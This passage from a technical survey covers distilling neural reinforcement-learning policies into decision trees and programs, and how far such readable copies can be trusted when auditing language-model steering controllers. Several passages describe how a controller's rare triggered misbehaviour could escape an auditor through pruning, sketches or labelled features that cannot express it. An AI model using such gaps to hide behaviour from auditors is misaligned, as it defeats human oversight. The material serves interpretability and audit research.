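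$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_N + \tilde{O}(1)$$

where $J$ is now the negative of the expected reward and $\varepsilon_N$ is the training error weighted by $l(s)$. DAgger's factor $u$ has gone, because the weights already account for costly mistakes. A copy can make many cheap mistakes and still have a small $\varepsilon_N$, provided that it is accurate in the states that matter.

The proof applies to a general version of the algorithm, called Q-DAgger, and requires a training loss that is convex in the copy's parameters. A convex loss has, roughly, a single valley, so training can't get stuck in a worse one. The loss for decision trees isn't convex, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, and they describe VIPER's use of CART as a heuristic. The bound is therefore a good reason to try the weights, but it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular tree.

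Even if the proof covered trees, it would have two other limits. The number of rounds it requires grows with $T^2$, so a reply of hundreds of tokens would need far more than the 80 rounds used in the largest experiment whose round count is known. And if the permitted trees are too small to imitate the original, $\varepsilon_N$ is large and the bound, though still true, is too loose to be useful.

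### Tree sizes and scores

VIPER's trees nevertheless did well in practice.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the maximum possible. The cart-pole tree is a single test with two outcomes. The half-cheetah tree has thousands of branches, so it could be read in principle but is too large to read in practice.

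On Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues also looked for the smallest tree that reached a given score with each method.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (level with the opponent) | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER needed between 4 and 27 times fewer nodes. Both methods needed many more nodes to gain the last point. Raising the score from 20 to 21 made VIPER's tree six times as large, so someone who wants to read the policy might prefer the copy that plays slightly worse.

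Copying becomes harder when several controllers act together, as in the version of CRL that makes a choice at each of 26 layers. One could copy each layer's policy separately while the other layers keep their original policies, but the copies might fail when they all run together. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, studied the same problem in teams of game-playing agents. Their method grows all the trees together, one level at a time, and collects new data with all the trees running. It also drops training examples where it predicts that too few of the other agents' trees will choose correctly. With trees limited to six levels, these teams coordinated better than teams of trees copied separately.

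### Trees trained directly for reward

If the aim is a good readable controller, one can skip the original and train a tree for reward from the start. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, do this with integer programming. Their program has a variable $x_{s,a}$ for how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, and it maximizes

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, r(s,a)$$

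where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward. One set of constraints makes the frequencies consistent with how the environment moves between states. Another forces $x_{s,a}$ to zero unless a tree of the permitted size picks $a$ in $s$. Given enough time, the solver finds the best such tree and proves that there is none better.

Optimal trees with seven questions came close to the best unrestricted policy in 8 of 13 small environments, and VIPER's size-limited trees did significantly worse than these optimal trees. Vos and Verwer attribute the gap to imitation. A small tree can't match a complicated policy in every state, so training it to imitate one uses some of its few questions on states that the finished tree never reaches.

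The method requires a full table of states and transition probabilities. No such table exists for a language model, so the method can't be applied to steering in its current form.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a table, but it has trouble building trees. In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) tested it on a four-cell grid where the best tree contains a single question. The learner either asks a question about its position or makes a move, and it can use only the answers it has received since its last move. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, found the best tree in 3% of runs. When it could see its position and didn't have to build a tree, it found the best policy in 50% of runs.

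The learner can't tell the cells apart until it asks a question, so the value of a question depends on which cells the learner tends to be in, and that changes as its policy changes. This difficulty disappeared on a classification problem, where actions don't affect what comes next, and the same kind of algorithm reliably found the best tree. Kohler and colleagues recommend either imitation or trees whose shape is fixed in advance.

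SYMPOL takes the second route and trains a tree of fixed depth with PPO, the method that CRL uses for its network (*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, 2024). A person reads the same tree that PPO optimized, so nothing is lost in copying. In the experiments in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), each tree could have up to 255 nodes, but pruning left an average of 50.5. SYMPOL was consistently among the best interpretable methods on control tasks.

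A developer who hasn't yet built a steering controller could train a decision tree directly, with no need to check that it matches a network. An auditor who receives a finished neural controller needs a tree copied from it, because a tree trained separately for the same reward may earn that reward in a completely different way.

### Pruning

CART tends to grow as many branches as it is allowed, even on easy tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) start from trees with up to 1,024 leaves and prune them. One operation merges neighbouring leaves that give the same action, which never changes which action the tree chooses. Another cuts the tree at a given depth, and a third cuts it wherever one action already dominates a branch.

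The fourth method, which did best in most environments, counts how often the running policy visits each node, removes the least visited nodes in batches, and measures the reward after each removal. If the reward has dropped too far, the method restores the batch, splits it in half and tries each half separately, so that it keeps nodes that are rarely visited but important. Its last step reduced a cart-pole tree from eight leaves to six without hurting performance. The results were less clear on a version of LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land.

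| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the original network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 89.8% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62.1% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52.4% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78.4% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70.4% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than one with 116. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can remove overfitted branches, but the rewards have a spread of roughly 90 to 165 points around each average, so chance may explain some of the difference.

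On two simulated robots, even the unpruned trees scored only about half as much as the networks they copied (5,023 against 8,898 on half-cheetah, and 1,815 against 3,917 on a walking robot). Ringer and Tokic attribute this to the limit of 1,024 leaves. On another version of LunarLander, the tree scored 233 and the original only 149. The tree is the better controller there, but to score so much higher it must behave differently from the original in some important states.

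Pruning by visits can hide objectionable behavior from an auditor. A steering controller might misbehave only when a prompt mentions an unusual topic. If the branch for that topic is rarely used and has little effect on the average reward, this method will remove it, and the tree will no longer show the behavior even though the controller still has it.

### Cells with a linear rule in each

A tree with a fixed action in each leaf needs many leaves to approximate a policy whose output varies smoothly. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) instead divides the states into cells, each with its own linear rule for the action. Each state belongs to the cell with the nearest centre.

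The method starts with one cell and fits its rule to records of the original policy. It then uses the original policy's critic to estimate how well the copied action would do in states far from the cell's centre. It groups the states with the lowest estimates into clusters, makes each cluster's centre the centre of a new cell, and fits all the rules again. For comparison, Deproost and colleagues also placed new cells at random.

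| Task | Original's reward | Critic-driven copy | Cells | Random copy | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 13.4 | 6.4 |
| MountainCar | 93.7 | 90.8 | 5.8 | 91.9 | 14.4 |
| LunarLander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 55.9 | 160.8 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 116.7 | 195.1 | 363.8 |

These figures are averages over 20 runs. The critic mainly makes the copies smaller. On the first three tasks, they get similar rewards with about a third to just over half as many cells. On BipedalWalker, the hardest task, the critic also improves the reward, though the copy still gets over a quarter less than the original policy.

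The critic's estimates are a cruder guide than VIPER's weights. They show where the copy's action has a low value, but don't compare that value with the value of the original policy's action. The method may therefore add cells where the copy is already right but every action leads to a poor result.

In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. One of the copies has only three cells. In the middle one, where the car starts, the force is

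$$F = -1.846\,x + 39.945\,v - 1.567$$

where $x$ is the car's position and $v$ its velocity. At $x = -0.573$ with the car at rest, $F$ is about −0.51, so the car backs up the left-hand hill. When it returns to the same place at a velocity of 0.03, $F$ is about +0.69, and the same rule pushes it to the right. In the last cell, the rule is simply to push right with a force of 1. A reader can check by hand that this policy rocks the car back and forth, as it should.

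The cells' boundaries are harder to interpret than their rules. MountainCar's state has two numbers, so the cells can be drawn on paper. BipedalWalker's has 24, and Deproost and colleagues found it hard to tell from a two-dimensional plot why cells clustered where they did. Gemma 2 2B's residual stream has 2,304, so "nearest to this centre" would mean very little to a reader.

### The Pong agents that followed the wrong paddle

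The best evidence that reading a copy can reveal something important comes from Pong, a game in which two players bat a ball back and forth. Neural agents have played it extremely well for years. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained a small neural network to choose moves from named properties of the objects on the screen, such as their positions, and relations between them, such as distances. They then used VIPER to copy the network into a decision tree.

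The researchers followed the tree's path for one moment of play and found that the move depended on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and its opponent's. The agent was largely ignoring the ball. They then found that the game programs the opponent to follow the ball with a slight delay. In a sample of play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable signal.

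To test this explanation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it playing as before. The agents' scores fell to about the level of random play, although the change should have made little difference if they had been following the ball. Scores also fell this far for conventional deep agents that learn from the screen image, so the flaw wasn't specific to the new design or to the copy.

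Importance maps, a more common way of explaining such agents, had missed it. These maps highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's choice. They marked the ball and both paddles, all of which a good player might watch, but did not show how the agent used each object. The tree showed which quantity the agent's move depended on.

To correct this, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the inputs and retrained the agent. The new agent could play with the opponent visible or invisible, and its average score in the ordinary game was 17.5, compared with 17.2 before. In a separate test, they kept the opponent in the inputs but gave extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, and that agent did not rely on the opponent either.

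Other work supports the finding. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had suggested that agents trained against an opponent that always tracks the ball use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) later identified the same flaw without using a decision tree, by training a Pong network with very few connections.

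The tree provided the hypothesis, and the experiment with the invisible opponent confirmed it. The same approach should work for steering. If a tree copied from a controller suggests that the controller adds doubt whenever the text contains a numbered list, an auditor can remove the list and see whether the controller still adds doubt.

The discovery also depended on which inputs the tree could test. VIPER's original tree for Atari Pong, which achieved a perfect score, used only the ball and the player's own paddle as inputs. If the network it copied had been following the opponent, the tree could only have expressed this as following the ball. A tree that copies a steering controller would likewise be unable to test anything missing from the SAE's features. If the controller relied on the unlabelled remainder of the activation, the tree would attribute the controller's choices to whichever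 labelled features correlated with that remainder.

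## Copying a neural policy into a program

The decision trees that VIPER fits test the current state and return a fixed action. A program can also remember earlier states, do arithmetic, and reuse definitions. A short program can therefore copy some policies that would need a very large tree, and others that no tree that tests only the current state could copy.

A driver leaving a tight parking space moves forward and left until the car gets too close to the one in front, then back and right, and repeats this until the car can clear the space. Halfway between the two parked cars, the correct move depends on which phase the driver is in, which can't be determined from the car's position alone. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, point out that a decision tree could manage this too if its inputs included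 the last action, so whether a copy has memory depends partly on the inputs it is given.

CRL's network reads only the current activation, but CRL's choices also depend on which features were active earlier in the reply. Cho and colleagues start each reply with a small set of permitted features and add each feature once it becomes active. The same activation vector can therefore lead to different choices early and late in a reply.

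### Policy languages and sketches

There are infinitely many programs, so a search for one needs limits. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) limit the search in two stages. The first is a policy language, which restricts programs to constants, variables, basic operators such as addition and if-then-else, and two operations on past sensor readings. `peek` reads a sensor's value at a chosen moment, and `fold` combines a run of values, for instance by adding up the last five.

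A sketch then fixes the rough shape of the program and leaves holes for the search to fill. If $[\mathcal{S}]$ is the set of programs that fit sketch $\mathcal{S}$, and $R(e)$ is the reward that program $e$ earns, the aim is to find

$$e^* = \arg\max_{e \in [\mathcal{S}]} R(e)$$

For a simulated racing car, the sketch looked roughly like this, with holes in square brackets:

```
if [weighted sum of sensor readings] > 0:
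    [gain] * error + [gain] * sum of recent errors + [gain] * latest change
else:
    the same formula with other numbers, or another "if"
```

Each branch is a PID controller, the three-term feedback law that PID Steering applies to a language model's layers. Verma and colleagues chose this structure because they already knew that switching between PID controllers works well for driving.

### Neurally directed program search

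Filling the holes by trial and error works badly because a small change to a program can greatly change its reward. Verma and colleagues therefore use a trained neural policy to guide the search, a method they call neurally directed program search (NDPS).

1. Train a neural policy by reinforcement learning, let it drive a lap, and record the sensor readings and its actions.
2. Generate a pool of programs that come close to those actions, try them in the simulator, and start from the one with the highest reward.
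3. Drive a lap with the current program, look up what the neural policy would have done at each moment, and add the answers to the data.
4. List programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, tune their numbers, and keep the program whose actions are closest to the neural policy's.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reward stops rising.

Step 3 is DAgger's remedy for drift. Without it, twelve hours of search found no program that could finish a lap. The same happened without the sketch. Without the neural policy as a guide, the search found a slow program for the easier of two tracks (2:07 per lap) and none for the harder one.

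NDPS uses the neural policy to guide its search and the reward to determine when to stop. Like VIPER, it is designed to find a good policy, which may not be the most faithful copy of the neural one.

### The driver that used two sensors

The car had 29 sensors. The acceleration program that NDPS found reads two of them, the engine speed and the car's distance from the middle of the track. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44 if the car is almost exactly in the middle and 0.40 otherwise. It then computes

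$$a = 3.97\,(g - r_t) + 0.01 \sum_{k=0}^{4} (g - r_{t-k}) + 48.79\,(r_{t-1} - r_t)$$

where $g$ is the target and $r_t$ the latest engine speed. Suppose the car is off-centre and the last five readings were 0.37, 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 and 0.38. The first term contributes 0.079 and the second 0.001, because the engine is below its target. The third contributes −0.488 because the engine is speeding up, so the result is about −0.41. A reader can see from this that the program mostly resists sudden changes in engine speed, which would be very hard to learn from a network's weights.

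| | Neural policy | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Lap time, easier track | 0:54 | 1:02 |
| Lap time, harder track | 1:50 | 2:39 |
| Spread of steering actions, easier track | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Spread of steering actions, harder track | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Unfamiliar tracks completed | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The program is 13% slower than the network on the easier track and 45% slower on the harder one, but it steers much more smoothly and finishes on tracks where the network crashes. Most of its skill comes from the PID formula that people put into the sketch. When Verma and colleagues banned "if", the program's lap times were 1:02 and 2:45.

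Researchers often cited the transfer result as evidence that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour and colleagues suspected that the program simply drove more slowly, which makes unfamiliar bends easier. They trained new networks with a reward that put less weight on speed. On the easier track, 13 of 30 networks learned to finish a lap, and 76% and 69% of those also finished on its two unfamiliar tracks. On the harder track, only four of 15 learned to finish, but all four also finished on both of its unfamiliar tracks. These results show that networks can transfer too, although most training runs failed.

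The transfer result warns auditors against relying on the program to predict the network's behavior. On those four tracks the program finishes and the network crashes, so an auditor who studied the program would have failed to predict the crashes, the most important part of the network's behavior there.

Such gaps may arise because the programming language cannot express what the network does. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduces PROPEL, the successor to NDPS, which reduces the gap by keeping the neural policy close to what a program can express during training. A developer could train a steering controller this way, but the method doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished controller.

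The other option is to allow longer programs. *Programmatic Policy Extraction by Iterative Local Search* (2022) copied a network that swings a pendulum upright. After four rounds, the search found this program for the torque:

$$x_1 \cos\!\big(\exp(\mathrm{sign}(x_3 + \exp(x_2)^2 - 1))\big)$$

Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ encode the pendulum's angle and $x_3$ is its angular velocity. The sign is either 1 or −1, so the cosine takes only two values. The program multiplies $x_1$ by −0.91 if $x_3 + \exp(x_2)^2$ is above 1, and by 0.93 if it is below. By round 56, the program had grown to 121 symbols. It resembled the network more closely, but performed only slightly better and was much harder to read.

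### Translating a ReLU network exactly

A program can copy a ReLU network exactly. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) uses the fact that a ReLU neuron either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once we know which neurons output zero, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs.

Their example has two inputs and three hidden neurons:

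$$z_1 = -2.7x_1 - 0.8x_2 - 0.4, \quad z_2 = 0.2x_1 + 2.0x_2 + 0.6, \quad z_3 = x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 1.2$$

The output is $-2.0$ times the first neuron, minus 2.4 times the second, plus 1.2 times the third, plus 1.4. For $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = -0.5$, the values are −1.35, −0.30 and 1.75, so only the third neuron is on. The output is then

$$1.2\,(x_1 - 0.1x_2 + 1.2) + 1.4 = 1.2x_1 - 0.12x_2 + 2.84 = 3.5$$

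The tree checks whether $z_1$ is above zero, then does the same for $z_2$ and $z_3$, and each leaf holds the weighted sum for that combination of results. Orfanos and Lelis prove that the tree and the network give the same output for every input.

The tree has one level per neuron, so a network with 32 neurons can give up to 4.3 billion leaves. In 100 runs of each of eight control tasks, inputs to networks of this size reached only between about 200 and 5,000 leaves. Removing the unused branches makes the tree much smaller, but the proof no longer covers inputs that would have reached them.

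Very small networks give the most readable results. A network with one hidden neuron learned to drive the underpowered car in MountainCar, and the tree copied from it had a single test. Orfanos and Lelis dropped the small terms by hand, which left the rule "if the car is moving left, accelerate left; otherwise, accelerate right." This simplified rule is no longer an exact copy of the network, but the average reward fell only from 92.8 to 92.2.

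This method can't translate CRL's policy exactly because CRL uses tanh, which isn't linear over any interval. The boundaries where the policy switches from one feature to another are therefore generally curved, and a finite tree of weighted sums can only approximate them. Replacing tanh with ReLU and retraining would allow an exact translation, but the tree would be unreadable. With 2,304 hidden neurons, the number of possible leaves has 694 digits, and each test would be a weighted sum of 2,304 unlabelled coordinates.

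A weighted sum can be easy to read if it has only a few named terms. A factory scheduling program in *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) adds up five named quantities to decide whether to start with the jobs that have the most work left. A reader can see that having more operations available favours this rule (weight +1.20) and that more variation in their durations counts against it (−1.84). A sum over thousands of coordinates would be too long to read this way. Orfanos and Lelis assumed that their trees were interpretable and did not test it.

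A developer who wanted a translatable version of CRL could also copy their choice to keep the policy network small and let the critic be as large as necessary, since only the policy has to become a program.

### Programs that a person can edit

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) presents INTERPRETER, a method that fits a decision tree to a neural policy and writes it out as Python "if" statements. Each test in the tree uses either one feature or the difference between two, such as the ball's height minus the paddle's. With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the neural policies on six of eight Atari games, where trees restricted to single features scored far lower. The programs failed on two simulated walking robots.

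Because the copy is ordinary code, a person can change it. In Seaquest, a submarine is supposed to rescue divers, but the game's reward doesn't encourage this. The researchers added one line that sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board, and the share of games with at least one rescue rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. One of the six tests in their Pong program had the familiar flaw of following the opponent's paddle. They replaced the opponent's height with the ball's in that test, and the program could then cope with an opponent that stood still, without retraining.

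Such edits can have side effects. INTERPRETER also copied a human expert's schedule for fertilising maize, which gives doses of 27, 35 and 54 after 39, 45 and 80 days. The program reproduced the expert's actions with 100% accuracy, but its first test checks whether an amount of nitrogen minus the days since planting is below −17.5. Judging by the numbers, the amount seems to be the running total applied so far. If so, the test gets both later dates right by coincidence, because 27 − 45 and 62 − 80 are both −18. Someone who raised the first dose to 30 would also unintentionally delay the second by three days.

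Editing a copy also leaves the original network unchanged. To benefit from the edit, a developer would have to run the edited program instead of the network.

### Programs learned as neural networks

Training can also produce networks that are easier to turn into programs. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) train small networks on logical tasks about families and graphs, and extract a formula from each network. Later networks can use a network that passes a check as a component.

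One task was to decide whether a path of at most six steps leads from one point to another. The network could use two earlier components, one for paths of up to two steps and one for paths of up to four. The extracted formula accepts a pair of points if a path of up to four steps connects them, or if some third point is within two steps of the first and four steps of the second. The researchers proved that the formula is correct for every finite graph in the class they defined.

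The networks' hidden units are sigmoids, which are as curved as tanh. Exact extraction still works because the inputs are yes-or-no facts and the final answer is also yes or no. For "has a father", the network's output is about −8.4 for a person without one and +15.4 for a person with one, so its sign gives the rule. CRL's inputs are continuous, so this argument doesn't carry over directly. Raw formulas can also be very long. One had 355,428 characters before simplification reduced it to a short rule about being next to a red point.

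The check requires someone to know the correct rule in advance. Two networks made no errors in validation or testing but were still wrong, because they relied on the graph having at least one point that wasn't red. The researchers found this by comparing the formulas with the correct ones, but an auditor of a steering controller has no correct formula to use.

### Programs written by language models

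In the newest work, a language model writes the program. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Code to Control*, give a model the names of the objects in a game and the available actions, and ask for a Python policy. The policy plays a game, and the model revises it after reading a record of what happened. For Pong, one version moved the paddle towards the ball's current height and lost by 8 points. The record showed the paddle arriving late, so the next version aimed for where the ball would be five steps later:

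```
target = ball.y + 5 * ball.dy
```

It also moved the paddle whenever it was more than 4 pixels from the target, rather than 8, and won by 18 points. Not every revision helps, so the method has to keep the best program found so far. Across six Atari games, 72% of episodes scored below the best earlier program in the same run.

For simulated robots, the language model writes only a list of quantities to compute, and a random search fits the weights that turn them into movements. The list serves as a sketch, written by the language model instead of an expert. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) splits the work similarly and produces programs of under 35 lines, all but one with fewer than ten tunable numbers. It leaves programs that remember past observations to future work.

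Other systems differ mainly in how they improve the code. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) has a language model mutate and recombine programs, and *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) also gives the model images of each policy's behaviour. *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of writing a driving policy among three language models, which plan the tactics, write the code and diagnose crashes. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026), coding agents read the environment's source code before writing a policy. Reading the source code would help little with steering, because the environment is a language model whose behaviour depends on billions of weights.

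These methods search for programs that do a task well, regardless of how an existing network behaves. *Iterative Policy Refinement through Semantic Rollout Analysis* (2026) comes closer to copying, because generated code sets the program's structure and demonstrations determine its numerical values. The demonstrations could come from a neural controller, and one could also score the programs by how often they agree with it.

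A language model asked to rewrite a controller as a program may draw on its prior knowledge to write a sensible policy instead of the one the controller follows. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues raise the same concern about using language models to explain game-playing agents. A program with the rule "add doubt when the topic is medicine" would look convincing even if the controller did something less intuitive.

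### A sketch for a steering controller

All these methods rely on something that people supply beforehand.

| Work | Form of the program | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Verma and colleagues | nested "if" statements with PID formulas | named sensors and a suitable sketch |
| Orfanos and Lelis | tree of weighted sums | a small ReLU network |
| Kohler and colleagues (INTERPRETER) | "if" statements over features and differences | named features, few enough to compare in pairs |
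| Hara and Watanabe | logical formula | a correct rule to check against |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Python code | named objects or joints, and a score |
| Zeng and colleagues | Python decision tree | a summary of the road and nearby cars |

None of them copies a steering controller, but they suggest what a sketch for CRL might look like. Letters in brackets are holes:

```
permitted = starting set + every feature active so far in this reply
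topic     = highest value of feature [A] over the last [n] tokens
if topic > [t] and feature [B] < [u] and [C] is in permitted:
    amplify [C]
else:
    amplify [D]
```

The first line has no holes because Cho and colleagues have already published that rule in readable form. The last line must name a feature because CRL amplifies one at every token, and [D] should come from the starting set so that it is always permitted. A real copy would need many more branches. For FSRL, the program would instead compute a short weighted sum of features for each lever, then apply the adapter's own threshold.

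SAE features replace the car's sensors here, and there are far more of them. Each letter in the sketch could stand for any of 16,384 features, so even this small program has about $7 \times 10^{16}$ versions before anyone tunes a threshold. INTERPRETER would have to consider 134 million pairwise differences between features, and it ran out of memory on games with up to about 200 features until the researchers removed those that never changed. An auditor would have to narrow the choice first, for example by allowing only levers that appear in the intervention log and inputs that are active reasonably often, although restricting the inputs this way could exclude a rare trigger.

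A sketch can also hide part of the controller's behaviour. Suppose a controller adds doubt at the second and third tokens of every reply. If the sketch has no way to count tokens, the search will fill its holes with whatever features tend to be active near the start of a reply, and the program will appear to respond to the concepts in their labels. Adding a token counter takes one line. It is also useful to include the size of the SAE's unlabelled remainder as an input. If this makes the copy noticeably more accurate, the labelled features are probably missing something the controller uses, although the size alone can't show what it is.

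## Whether a readable copy tells the truth about the original

A tree or program distilled from a neural controller is a separate policy, so what a person learns by reading it applies to the original only as far as the two match. A copy can make the same choices as the original (fidelity), earn the same reward, or make its choices for the same reasons. It can have any one of these properties without the other two, and people who call a copy "faithful" often don't say which they mean.

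A hypothetical controller amplifies the "expressions of doubt" feature when the "names of medicines" feature is above 1.0, and otherwise changes nothing. In this example, 1,000 tokens of medical conversation include 20 where the medicines feature is above 1.0, 600 where it is between 0.1 and 1.0, and 380 where it is lower.

| Copy | Same choice as the original | Same reward | Same grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
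| Never moves anything | 98% of tokens | no | no |
| Amplifies "safety warnings" at every token | 0% | yes | no |
| Amplifies doubt when "names of medicines" is above 0.1 | 40% | no | yes |

The copy that does nothing scores 98% because the original rarely acts. The copy that adds safety warnings happens to get as many answers right, but in a different way. The last copy responds to the right feature, but at such low levels of that feature that the answers express doubt throughout.

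### Same choices with different results or reasons

Real copies show similar gaps. In *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Chen and Tan (2023) copied neural policies for battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Their method, FIPE, adds a penalty to the training reward when the copy disagrees with the original. These are their results for a battle in which the policy commands eight marines.

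| Copy | Agreement with the original | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, DAgger | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, FIPE | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, FIPE | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The agreement scores are almost the same, but the copies range from hopeless to good, presumably because some wrong choices do far more damage than others. In a smaller battle with three marines, VIPER's tree agreed with the original less often than DAgger's (66.0% against 71.7%) but won about as often (77.8% against 77.2%). Liu and colleagues attribute such results to VIPER's cost-weighted loss, which favours reward over agreement. FIPE's tree reached 89.3% agreement in the same battle and won 87.7% of the time.

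Two models can also make the same choices in different ways. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of models that predict whether a person will reoffend. Most of them use age and criminal history but not race. Race correlates with both in the US data, so a copy could use race instead and still make much the same predictions. A reader of that copy would wrongly conclude that the original uses race.

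Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may depend on race only through other inputs that correlate with it. If so, ProPublica's account of how COMPAS works is wrong, though the system's results could still differ across races.

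*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as a problem of identifiability. If the available tests can't distinguish two explanations, both will fit equally well, even if they contradict each other. Finding out what a model bases its predictions on requires inputs for which the possible explanations predict different outputs. In Rudin's example, changing a person's recorded race while keeping age and criminal history the same would change the copy's prediction but not the original's.

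### What an agreement score counts

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use the standard definition of fidelity. For an original $b$, a copy $c$ and a set of inputs $X$,

$$\text{fidelity}(c) = \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[c(x) = b(x)]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two make the same choice and 0 otherwise.

A copy can easily score high on fidelity when the original's choices vary little. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained several agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, and one took the same action throughout the recorded games. A copy that always takes that action has perfect fidelity on those records, but a reader learns nothing from it about when the agent might act differently.

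A simple agreement score would also be misleading for FSRL. Its adapter for Gemma 2 2B moves an average of 95 of 65,536 levers per token, so a copy that never moved any lever would match it on 99.86% of lever settings. A more useful score would count only the levers that the adapter or the copy moves, and compare the direction and size of each movement.

Requiring a copy to choose exactly the same feature as CRL can be too strict. An SAE dictionary may contain several features with nearly the same direction, so a copy that picks a close neighbour of CRL's feature counts as wrong even though it steers the model in almost the same way.

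When the output is a number, fidelity can measure how much of the original's variation the copy reproduces. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, defines it for a network $f$ and a linear copy $g$ as

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and a copy that always gives the network's average output scores 0. The copy scored 0.92 on a dataset of medical insurance costs. Eshbaugh then used the same kind of score to compare predictions with the actual costs. The network scored 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, and the copy scored 0.67.

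The copy therefore reproduced most of what the network does but missed what makes the network better than a simple model. It would have scored about 0.80 if its deviations from the network had been unrelated to the network's own errors, so the deviations must mostly have made those errors larger. This result comes from a single small dataset, but a copy of a steering controller could likewise reproduce thousands of routine choices and miss the few that improve the answers.

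### Agreement on other inputs

A fidelity score applies only to the inputs in $X$. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices and a linear copy of that network, both on data from the middle 80% of incomes only. The table gives both models' errors in the same units, and lower is better.

| Incomes | Fidelity | Network's error | Copy's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
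| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

The copy's fidelity fell sharply at the low end, where the network's behaviour was much less linear. At the high end fidelity stayed high, but the copy now predicted prices better than the network did, so anyone using it to judge the network's accuracy there would have been too optimistic.

Simplified copies of language models show the same weakness. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to predict closing brackets and then simplified the component that finds the matching opening bracket. When they kept only four dimensions of the vectors this component compares, the simplified model's predictions matched the original's nearly 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was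 still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

Another simplification made the component attend to one earlier position at a time. The resulting copy closely matched the original on new patterns, but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. A copy can therefore make the original look less or more capable than it is. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps between copies and originals in larger models that they trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger when a prediction required a precise rule, such as matching a bracket, than when many local clues supported it.

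These copies were simplified networks, which stay closer to the original's internal structure than a decision tree does, so there is little reason to expect a tree to do better on unfamiliar inputs. *Position* (2026), a paper about how to study AI training, recommends testing an explanation on inputs where the supposed mechanism should still work but competing shortcuts fail.

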